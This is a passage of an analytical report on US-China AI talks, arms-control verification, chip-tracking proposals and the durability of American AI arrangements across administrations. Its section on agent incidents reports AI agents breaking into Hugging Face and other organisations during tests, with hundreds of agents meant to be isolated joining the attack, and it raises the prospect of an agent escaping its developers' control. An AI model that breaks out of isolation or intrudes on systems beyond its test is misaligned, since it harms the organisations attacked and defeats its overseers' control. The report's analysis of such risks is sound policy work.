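None of these arrangements limits what either country may build. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals that both arm often end up poorer but in much the same relative position as if neither had, so they should be able to agree to stop. But each needs to know that the other is keeping the agreement, and the inspections that reveal cheating also reveal where a state's weapons are, how they work and what could defeat them. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without endangering the state that accepts it.

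Often no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These cases make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq is the most striking case. It had destroyed most of its banned weapons, yet it obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed this, partly because it feared that their findings would help the United States attack.

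A rough calculation shows how the possibility of a deal can disappear. Let mutual restraint be worth 10 to a state. Secret cheating would gain it another 12 if nobody noticed and cost it 8 if someone did. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, cheating stops paying when

12(1 − p) ≤ 8p

which means that p must be at least 0.6. Now let inspections of that strength expose secrets worth 25p to the inspected state. At p = 0.6 it loses 15, more than restraint is worth. The strongest inspections it would accept have p = 0.4, and at that level cheating pays. If a better method of inspection reduced the exposure to 10p, the state would lose only 6 at p = 0.6, and the deal would become possible.

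The history of arms control fits this fairly well. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles, whose silos each side could count by satellite. They did not accept inspectors at missile sites until 1987, when their relations had improved and what inspectors might see had become less dangerous to reveal.

Inspections expose more for AI than for missiles in one respect, because anyone with full access to a model's weights could copy the model. Testing a model also reveals its weaknesses, and studying how a laboratory trained it reveals methods that could help another country catch up. Chatham House argued about the summits that China cannot accept that kind of access. Trump likewise told reporters in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News.

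The American policy of containing China through export controls also makes it harder to agree on limits to AI training, because it gives China a reason to hide how many chips it has. Any such limit would probably start with a count of each country's chips. A full Chinese count would reveal chips that had reached China illegally and shortages that the controls had caused, and Washington could use that information to tighten the controls.

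Coe and Vaynman's theory also explains what is on the agenda. Two governments can compare testing methods without sharing the results, and can warn each other about incidents without inspectors. However, the theory assumes that both sides would choose restraint if they could trust each other, which is doubtful. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A leader who expects to win a race may refuse a limit even if he could fully verify the other side's compliance.

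### Checking chips instead of models

Much recent research on verification is about how to limit what inspections expose. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could learn much from the hardware without examining the model.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it is training, a short code calculated from the model's weights that does not reveal them. Inspectors would later check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the training runs the developer had declared. The sample can be small. If one chip in a hundred had taken part in a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The method only works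 if inspectors know about every data centre, because they cannot sample chips in a hidden one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines several methods for that reason. It describes six, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. If three independent methods each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a cheat, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. That would be enough in the earlier calculation, provided that none of the extra methods exposed new secrets.

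The most ambitious proposals are for hardware guarantees, in which the chip checks whether a computation follows the agreed rules and either reports only that it complies or refuses to run it. This would reveal very little about the computation, but both governments would have to trust whoever made the chip. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about security flaws in the H20, and American officials would hardly trust a guarantee from Huawei. Agreeing on common hardware may also become harder. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200 as Chinese companies tried to develop their own chips. If those companies use fewer American chips, any system of hardware checks would depend more on Chinese factories.

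These methods also apply mainly to training. They could help enforce a limit on the size of a training run, but they would be much less useful for checking how an army uses a finished model, which may run on a few chips inside a vehicle. The Shenzhen understanding would be harder to verify than a limit on new models, which may be one reason it has no details.

### Two governments on AI and three on nuclear weapons

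The structural explanation is strongest in explaining who takes part. A warning about a dangerous model is most useful from the country building it, and restraint matters most from a country that could otherwise build one. The United States and China have most of the world's computing power for AI, so Britain or India could contribute expertise to the dialogue but not much restraint. Each additional government would also be another possible source of leaks.

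Vladimir Putin also attended the Shenzhen summit, so its outcomes on nuclear weapons and AI can be compared. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) and its related coverage report that Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. By Bessent's account, the understanding on military AI was between Trump and Xi alone. The group was larger on nuclear risks, where Russia had more power because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but no leading AI developer.

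It is harder to claim that the United States and China are talking because they are near parity. Trump put the American lead at a year to a year and a half, and Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips. Both men had reason to exaggerate, but Segal's figures also showed a large American lead in computing power. In the nuclear case, Nuti argued that the superpowers began to cooperate when each became vulnerable to the other, and vulnerability does not require equality. A Chinese agent that escaped its developers' control could damage American networks even if American models were better. If mutual vulnerability is the reason for the talks, the harm each country's models can do matters more than the gap between their best models.

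The two countries agree less about who else should have a say. At APEC, Trump rejected global regulation that might "control or stifle" AI, while Xi argued for coordination between their two countries. China treats such coordination as a supplement to the UN. Xinhua reported that on 28 September China's foreign ministry endorsed both the UN's central role and further talks with Washington in the same statement. Trump's administration treats the bilateral talks as sufficient, or at least as the only kind it will accept. The structure of the international system can explain why the two countries talk to each other, but not why only China also wants a wider forum, since the distribution of AI capability gives both a reason to avoid giving other countries a vote. China may expect more support in a wider forum, judging by the founders of its Shanghai organisation.

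### Containment during the talks

The hegemonic explanation accounts for what the United States excluded from the talks. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing power three days before Trump met Xi. The day after the meeting, Bessent said remote access had been "curtailed" and that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Washington was willing to discuss testing and accidents while it restricted China's access to the chips it needed to catch up.

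This would be inconsistent only if the talks were meant to end the rivalry. A dominant state has a clear interest in a channel that reduces accidents without narrowing its lead, and less interest in an agreement that slows it down. The same pattern fits a structural account, in which two rivals refuse any agreement with unequal gains. The omitted terms favour the hegemonic explanation, because most of them would help China, such as access to chips and equal treatment in American markets. Washington's failure to obtain the terms it wanted counts against that explanation. It got no public Chinese commitment on military AI and no agreement on the name.

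Both governments may simply have chosen what was easy. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might start with something easy to show results and build trust. The incident channel is a similarly easy step on AI. Trump went to Shenzhen just after losing control of Congress in the midterm elections, which gave him a domestic reason to want results of any kind, but he had agreed to the channel before the vote.

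### The incidents with AI agents

Neither explanation accounts well for timing. The distribution of computing power did not change suddenly in the summer of 2026, but beliefs about risk may have. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. By 20 September, Bessent was discussing an incident channel with Chinese officials.

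The sequence suggests that the incidents changed how both governments saw the danger. A rival's intentions matter less if its companies cannot fully control their own systems, and an intrusion by a runaway agent might look like a deliberate attack. Bessent's concern about misunderstanding between the two systems fits this explanation. The two governments' specific promise to report incidents also fits, because a general wish for better relations could have produced another working group instead.

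There are good reasons to be cautious about attributing the agreement to these incidents. The Geneva talks took place two years before the incidents, and Xi had talked about keeping AI under human control long before them. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* shows that the two leaders' priorities still differed in September, with Trump stressing the American lead and Xi stressing oversight. The official accounts of the agreement do not give the incidents as the reason for it. If the incidents had an effect, they probably made the Trump administration more willing to discuss a danger that China already talked about in public. Evidence that American officials had proposed the channel before July would weaken even this claim.

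A shared fear of accidents also does not guarantee that either side will report them, because a warning reveals that a laboratory has lost control of something and, often, what that thing can do. Suppose an American AI agent has entered a Chinese company's network, and Beijing would retaliate with 50 units of damage if it mistook this for a deliberate attack. Suppose also that a warning would do Washington 6 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets. If Beijing has a 40 per cent chance of discovering the intrusion and a 50 per cent chance of then misreading it, the expected damage from silence is 50 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10, and Washington should send the warning. If the chance of discovery is only 20 per cent, the expected damage falls to 5, and Washington does better to say nothing. Each government will therefore tend to use the channel to report accidents that the other would probably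 have discovered anyway.

The burden of giving warnings is also uneven. The companies that disclosed the summer's intrusions were American, as one might expect, since the United States has the most advanced agents. If that continues, the United States will send more warnings than it receives, and China will learn something about American capabilities from each one. The states Grieco describes would notice this imbalance quickly, and it would give American officials a reason to leave the definition of an incident vague.

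## How changes of administration affect the agreements

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times. Trump must leave office in January 2029, and nothing the two governments have announced on AI would legally bind his successor. Most other American arrangements on AI are almost as easy to abandon. Whether they last depends partly on the legal instrument used and partly on whether the next government still wants them.

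### Legal instruments and how to undo them

An executive order is the easiest instrument to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a president can generally revoke any order a predecessor issued, and that Congress can nullify an order that relies on powers Congress delegated. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, how hard it is to reverse other policies depends on whether an agency made them through a policy statement or a formal rule. To undo a formal rule, an agency normally has to propose a new one, take comments and defend its reasons if someone sues. But Congress exempted export controls from most of these steps, and BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule just by announcing that it would.

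A political commitment, such as a summit declaration, creates no legal duty, so a president can drop it by saying so or by doing nothing. Legally, this is as easy as revoking an order, though other governments may complain. An executive agreement creates a legal duty, and Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* explains that international law treats it exactly like a treaty. Under US law, however, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, while an executive agreement rests on the president's own powers or, more often, on authority that Congress has granted by ordinary law.

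For the United States, treaties are harder to make than to leave. Carter ended the alliance with Taiwan without a Senate vote, and George W. Bush left a missile defence treaty with Russia the same way in 2002. Worried about this, Congress passed a law in 2023 that bars a president from withdrawing from NATO unilaterally. A president cannot repeal such a statute, though he might enforce it weakly.

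| Instrument | How a president can undo it | AI arrangements that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Sign another order | Biden's 2023 AI order; the American AI Exports Program |
| Regulation | Have the agency issue a new rule or stop enforcing the old one | Chip controls; the AI Diffusion Rule; the UAE's special status |
| Political commitment | Renounce or ignore it | Summit declarations; the network of safety institutes; the Political Declaration on military AI; Pax Silica; the Technology Prosperity Deals; the understandings with China |
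| Executive agreement | Usually give the partner notice | None known |
| Ratified treaty | Usually give notice, though Congress may object | None; the United States has only signed the Council of Europe convention |
| Statute | Persuade Congress to repeal it | The 2018 law behind the chip controls; three bills pending in December 2026 |

The UAE framework of May 2025 is hard to classify because the governments published only summaries of it, but it looks like a political commitment. If an American president repudiated the understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment, that would not cancel the Dutch and Japanese rules.

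### What Trump revoked and left

Biden's AI order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, and three days later ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. The reporting requirement still depended on the order when Biden left, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but had not finished it.

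Much else survived because it had another legal basis. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute after Biden's order, but within an existing agency, and the new administration kept it under a different name. The chip controls also survived, since they had never depended on the order.

A year later, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 35 international bodies outside the UN system and 31 inside it, in a memorandum of 7 January published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). None of them deals mainly with AI, but the list includes the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that has issued statements on AI and human rights, and the international climate panel, which critics of the UN's AI panel may see as its model. It also includes the UN climate convention, so Trump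 used a memorandum to order withdrawal from a treaty that the Senate had approved in 1992.

The change is smaller than the number 66 suggests. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) points out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and that only a handful of those are on the list. Many of the other entries are forums, funds or UN offices. One of them, the UN University, has no member states, so the United States cannot leave it. Trump stayed in the World Bank and kept the American veto in the Security Council, and he has been similarly selective about AI bodies.

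### Bills to put chip controls into law

Congress has come closest to making an AI policy hard for a president to reverse. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. Under its main condition, described in Mondaq's *“America First” For AI Chips*, a chipmaker seeking an export licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill.

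Three stronger measures were in the 2026 defence bill by early December.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China, and restrict remote access to them |
| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Start negotiations with allies on chipmaking equipment, then impose American controls on their companies |

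*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the original House version of the AI Overwatch Act, which was later changed, gave Congress 30 days to block individual licences, and that a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that the White House contributed the provisions on overseas data centres, although it had not endorsed any of the three bills.

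Industry groups objected that tracking chips would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. They had also doubted that tracking was technically possible, but this became harder to argue when Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can locate its chips.

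The midterm elections and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive gave the bills new momentum. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Neither is large enough to override a veto without Republican votes, but many Republicans support the bills. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its military spending.

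On 3 December the negotiators secured the last approval they needed from a committee chairman to include all three measures. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the final text was expected within days and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Neither chamber had yet voted on the text. If the measures were dropped again, their sponsors would have to start over in the new Congress in January.

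It is less clear how long the ban on chip sales would last. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a November draft of the AI Overwatch Act as permanent, whereas Eastland says the act would block sales for at least 18 months. A ban that began in January 2027 and lasted only 18 months would expire in July 2028, before Trump leaves office. It would stop him from trading the most advanced chips for Chinese minerals, as he did with the Affiliates Rule, but would not bind his successor.

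### The record after two inaugurations

Several AI arrangements have now been through a change of US president. The table shows what the United States did, since an arrangement may continue without it. "Altered" means that the United States continued to participate on different terms or resumed participation after a break.

| Arrangement | Form | After January 2021 | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
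| Biden's AI order | Unilateral | Did not exist | Ended |
| Chip controls on China | Unilateral | Kept: Biden retained earlier limits on Huawei and extended the method | Altered: Trump allowed more sales, then restricted rented computing power |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Unilateral | Did not exist | Ended |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Club | Kept: Biden continued the pressure on the Netherlands | Kept |
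| Arrangement with the UAE over G42 | Bilateral | Did not exist | Altered: larger, with new conditions |
| AI talks with China | Bilateral | Did not exist | Altered: a long gap, then higher-ranking officials |
| Network of safety institutes | Club | Did not exist | Altered: new name, smaller American role |
| OECD principles on AI | Multilateral | Kept | Apparently kept |
| Civilian summit declarations | Multilateral | Did not exist | Altered: refused in Paris, endorsed in New Delhi |
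| UN scientific panel | Multilateral | Did not exist | Altered: Washington opposed the panel's members |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Multilateral | Did not exist | Probably left inactive |
| REAIM summit texts | Multilateral | Did not exist | Ended: refused in A Coruña |
| Council of Europe convention | Multilateral | Did not exist | Left inactive: signed, not ratified |

The first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's non-binding principles in 2019, and Biden had little reason to drop them. All three arrangements that existed in some form in January 2021 continued. After January 2025, the record was much more mixed. Pax Silica, the Technology Prosperity Deals and the AI Exports Program are too recent to include here.

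### Why governments keep what they would not create

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gives the best-known argument for expecting arrangements to last. Keohane wanted to explain why the institutions the United States had built after 1945 still worked after its economic lead had shrunk. He argued that they give governments information about each other, make further agreements easier to reach, and make cheating more damaging to a government's reputation. They are also hard to build, so a government may keep an institution that it would not create now.

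Suppose an arrangement costs 20 to negotiate and 1 a year to maintain, and a government looks five years ahead. The government will create the arrangement only if its yearly benefit, v, satisfies 5(v − 1) ≥ 20, which means v must be at least 5. Once the arrangement exists, the government will keep it as long as v is at least 1. A new president who values it at 2 a year would therefore have no reason to leave, despite being unwilling to create it from scratch.

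If the same arrangement cost only 1 to negotiate, a government would create it whenever v was at least 1.2. Almost any president who would keep it would also have created it, so already being in place gives it little extra protection. Most AI declarations are like this. The equipment controls and the monitoring system at G42 are closer to the first case, because officials and companies spent years setting them up. The institutes' testing methods are in between.

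Keohane's argument about negotiation costs applies only if a state still sees some benefit in an agreement. The Trump administration thought the UN panel might lead to international control of AI, so it saw the panel as harmful, and lower negotiation costs would not change its mind.

### Alliances, organisations and new leaders

Research on older commitments suggests that elections do less damage to agreements than one might expect. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined whether countries abandoned bilateral alliances early between 1919 and 2001 when a new leader drew support from different domestic interests than the previous one. Such changes were associated with more early terminations in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies, even though democracies change leaders often.

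In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue that democratic elections and policymaking rules make leaders less willing and less able to change foreign policy. They found this stability in UN voting and economic sanctions, but not in trade, where democracies also changed policy when a leader with different supporters took over.

The exception matters because many AI arrangements are closer to trade than to alliances. They concern who may buy chips, and Washington has tied some of them to investment or tariffs. Most of them also do not go through the legislative process that slows change in a democracy. The reversal of the American vote on military AI at the UN is harder to reconcile with the research, but the research describes an average, and individual cases can differ from it.

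Withdrawal from international organisations is also rarer than the news suggests. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 cases between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. States that leave tend to have preferences far from those of other members or to be losing power, and they often hope to force a change in the organisation. Nationalism is not a consistent cause.

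In 2019 von Borzyskowski and Vabulas analysed about 200 withdrawals since 1945 and gave more weight than they do now to contagion, in which one exit leads to another. They now think most exits are isolated, but still find that states are more likely to follow a powerful one out. After Britain left the UN's industrial development organisation in 2012, eight other countries left by 2017. They may have shared Britain's complaints instead of following its example, and the same doubt applies to the governments that did not endorse the A Coruña text.

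About half of the states that leave an organisation return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan and returned under George W. Bush. It left again under Trump and was absent when UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. It returned under Biden, partly so that China would not set global standards without it. A third American withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

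All of these organisations have treaties, secretariats and regular meetings. The AI summits and the Political Declaration do not, so a government loses less by leaving them and has less leverage when it threatens to leave. A threat to quit a summit declaration would do little to make the other signatories change it.

### New presidents, changes of mind and shifts in power

An arrangement can change after an election for reasons other than the election. The revocation of Biden's order is a clear case of a new president acting on his own views, since it happened on his first day. The refusal of the A Coruña text a year later may be another, but by then relations with Europe had also worsened.

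Some of the sharpest changes happened with the same president in office. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* links the Trump administration's 2025 reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at Trump's Florida club. The administration also suspended the Affiliates Rule within weeks of applying it, and controlled Anthropic's models for only 18 days.

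US policy was equally erratic in November 2026. The Commerce Department restricted rented computing power on the 16th. A week later, as Lau and colleagues record, it blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia, the same day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang at Trump's urging.

Chinese observers seem to distinguish between Trump and the rest of his government. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) that the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that officials in Beijing blamed the latest restrictions on divisions within the administration, and therefore had a reason to stay close to the president. If they are right, an agreement can become less reliable even while the leader who made it is still in office and supports it.

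Unlike a change of administration, a shift in relative power would usually be gradual, and presidents of both parties should respond to it in similar ways. Leeds and Savun found in *Terminating Alliances* that states are more likely to break alliances after such shifts. The power of the United States and China in AI did not change suddenly around either inauguration, so there is no clear case of such a shift yet.

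Falling Chinese demand for American chips could leave any president with less to gain by withholding them or offering them for sale. Licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped. However, Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October. Beijing had also discouraged purchases, so demand may have fallen because of policy as much as Chinese progress.

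### Whether form predicts survival

Nyarko's study offers the best evidence that the choice of legal instrument affects how long an agreement lasts. He followed 7,966 American agreements listed as in force between 1982 and 2012, of which 5 per cent were treaties. He estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 per cent chance of ending during the period if it was a treaty and a 50 per cent chance if it was an executive agreement. The difference remained when he controlled for the president, the subject and the partner country.

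Nyarko thinks treaties last longer because winning the votes of two-thirds of the Senate shows that a president is serious. If so, treaties should have the greatest advantage over executive agreements when the Senate is hostile. His estimates imply that treaties had a 73 per cent lower risk of ending than executive agreements when the president had weak support there, and a 69 per cent lower risk when support was strong. This difference fits his explanation but is very small, and he calls the evidence preliminary.

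Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long each agreement was supposed to last. The United States and Taiwan signed four short agreements on farm exports between 1957 and 1967. Nyarko's measure would count each replacement as a failure, though the cooperation continued and the partners only adjusted the terms. The objection is strong, and it applies to AI agreements too. G42's approval expires in April 2027, but renewal on new terms would be a sign of durability.

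Koremenos also notes that executive agreements are usually bilateral and treaties usually multilateral. A study of durability may therefore mistake the effect of the number of parties for the effect of the legal instrument, or the reverse.

The type of instrument varies too little in AI to separate the two explanations, because nearly all the arrangements among states are political commitments on the American side. Among the ten in the table, all four bilateral deals and clubs were kept or altered after January 2025, compared with three of the six multilateral ones. The difference seems to favour small groups, but it could be due to chance. If the seven survivors were picked at random from the ten, they would include all four small-group arrangements one time in six. That probability rises to one in three if the Political Declaration turns out to be active, and falls to one in fourteen if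 American opposition to the UN panel is counted as an ending.

The small arrangements also serve different interests from the multilateral ones. Three of the four either restrict China's access to technology or manage the danger of conflict with it, aims that Biden and Trump shared. Most of the multilateral agreements concern safety, human rights or military restraint, on which the two presidents disagreed. The OECD principles survived despite being multilateral, probably because they required so little.

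The chip controls on China and the Diffusion Rule had the same form and used the same instrument, but Trump kept most of the China controls and ended the Diffusion Rule. The China controls had support in both parties, while the Diffusion Rule annoyed allies and limited American companies' sales to most of the world. At least in this pair, the underlying interest mattered more than the form or instrument.

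One pair is weak evidence, and the larger table is not much stronger. It covers two changes of administration, and Trump left office in one and took office in the other. His distrust of international bodies could explain most of the multilateral entries after January 2025, in which case they are better evidence about him than about multilateral agreements. The entries are not independent either, since a single decision to avoid global regulation may account for several of them. If a successor from the other party kept Pax Silica and returned to the REAIM summits, the current pattern would look like a feature of one presidency.
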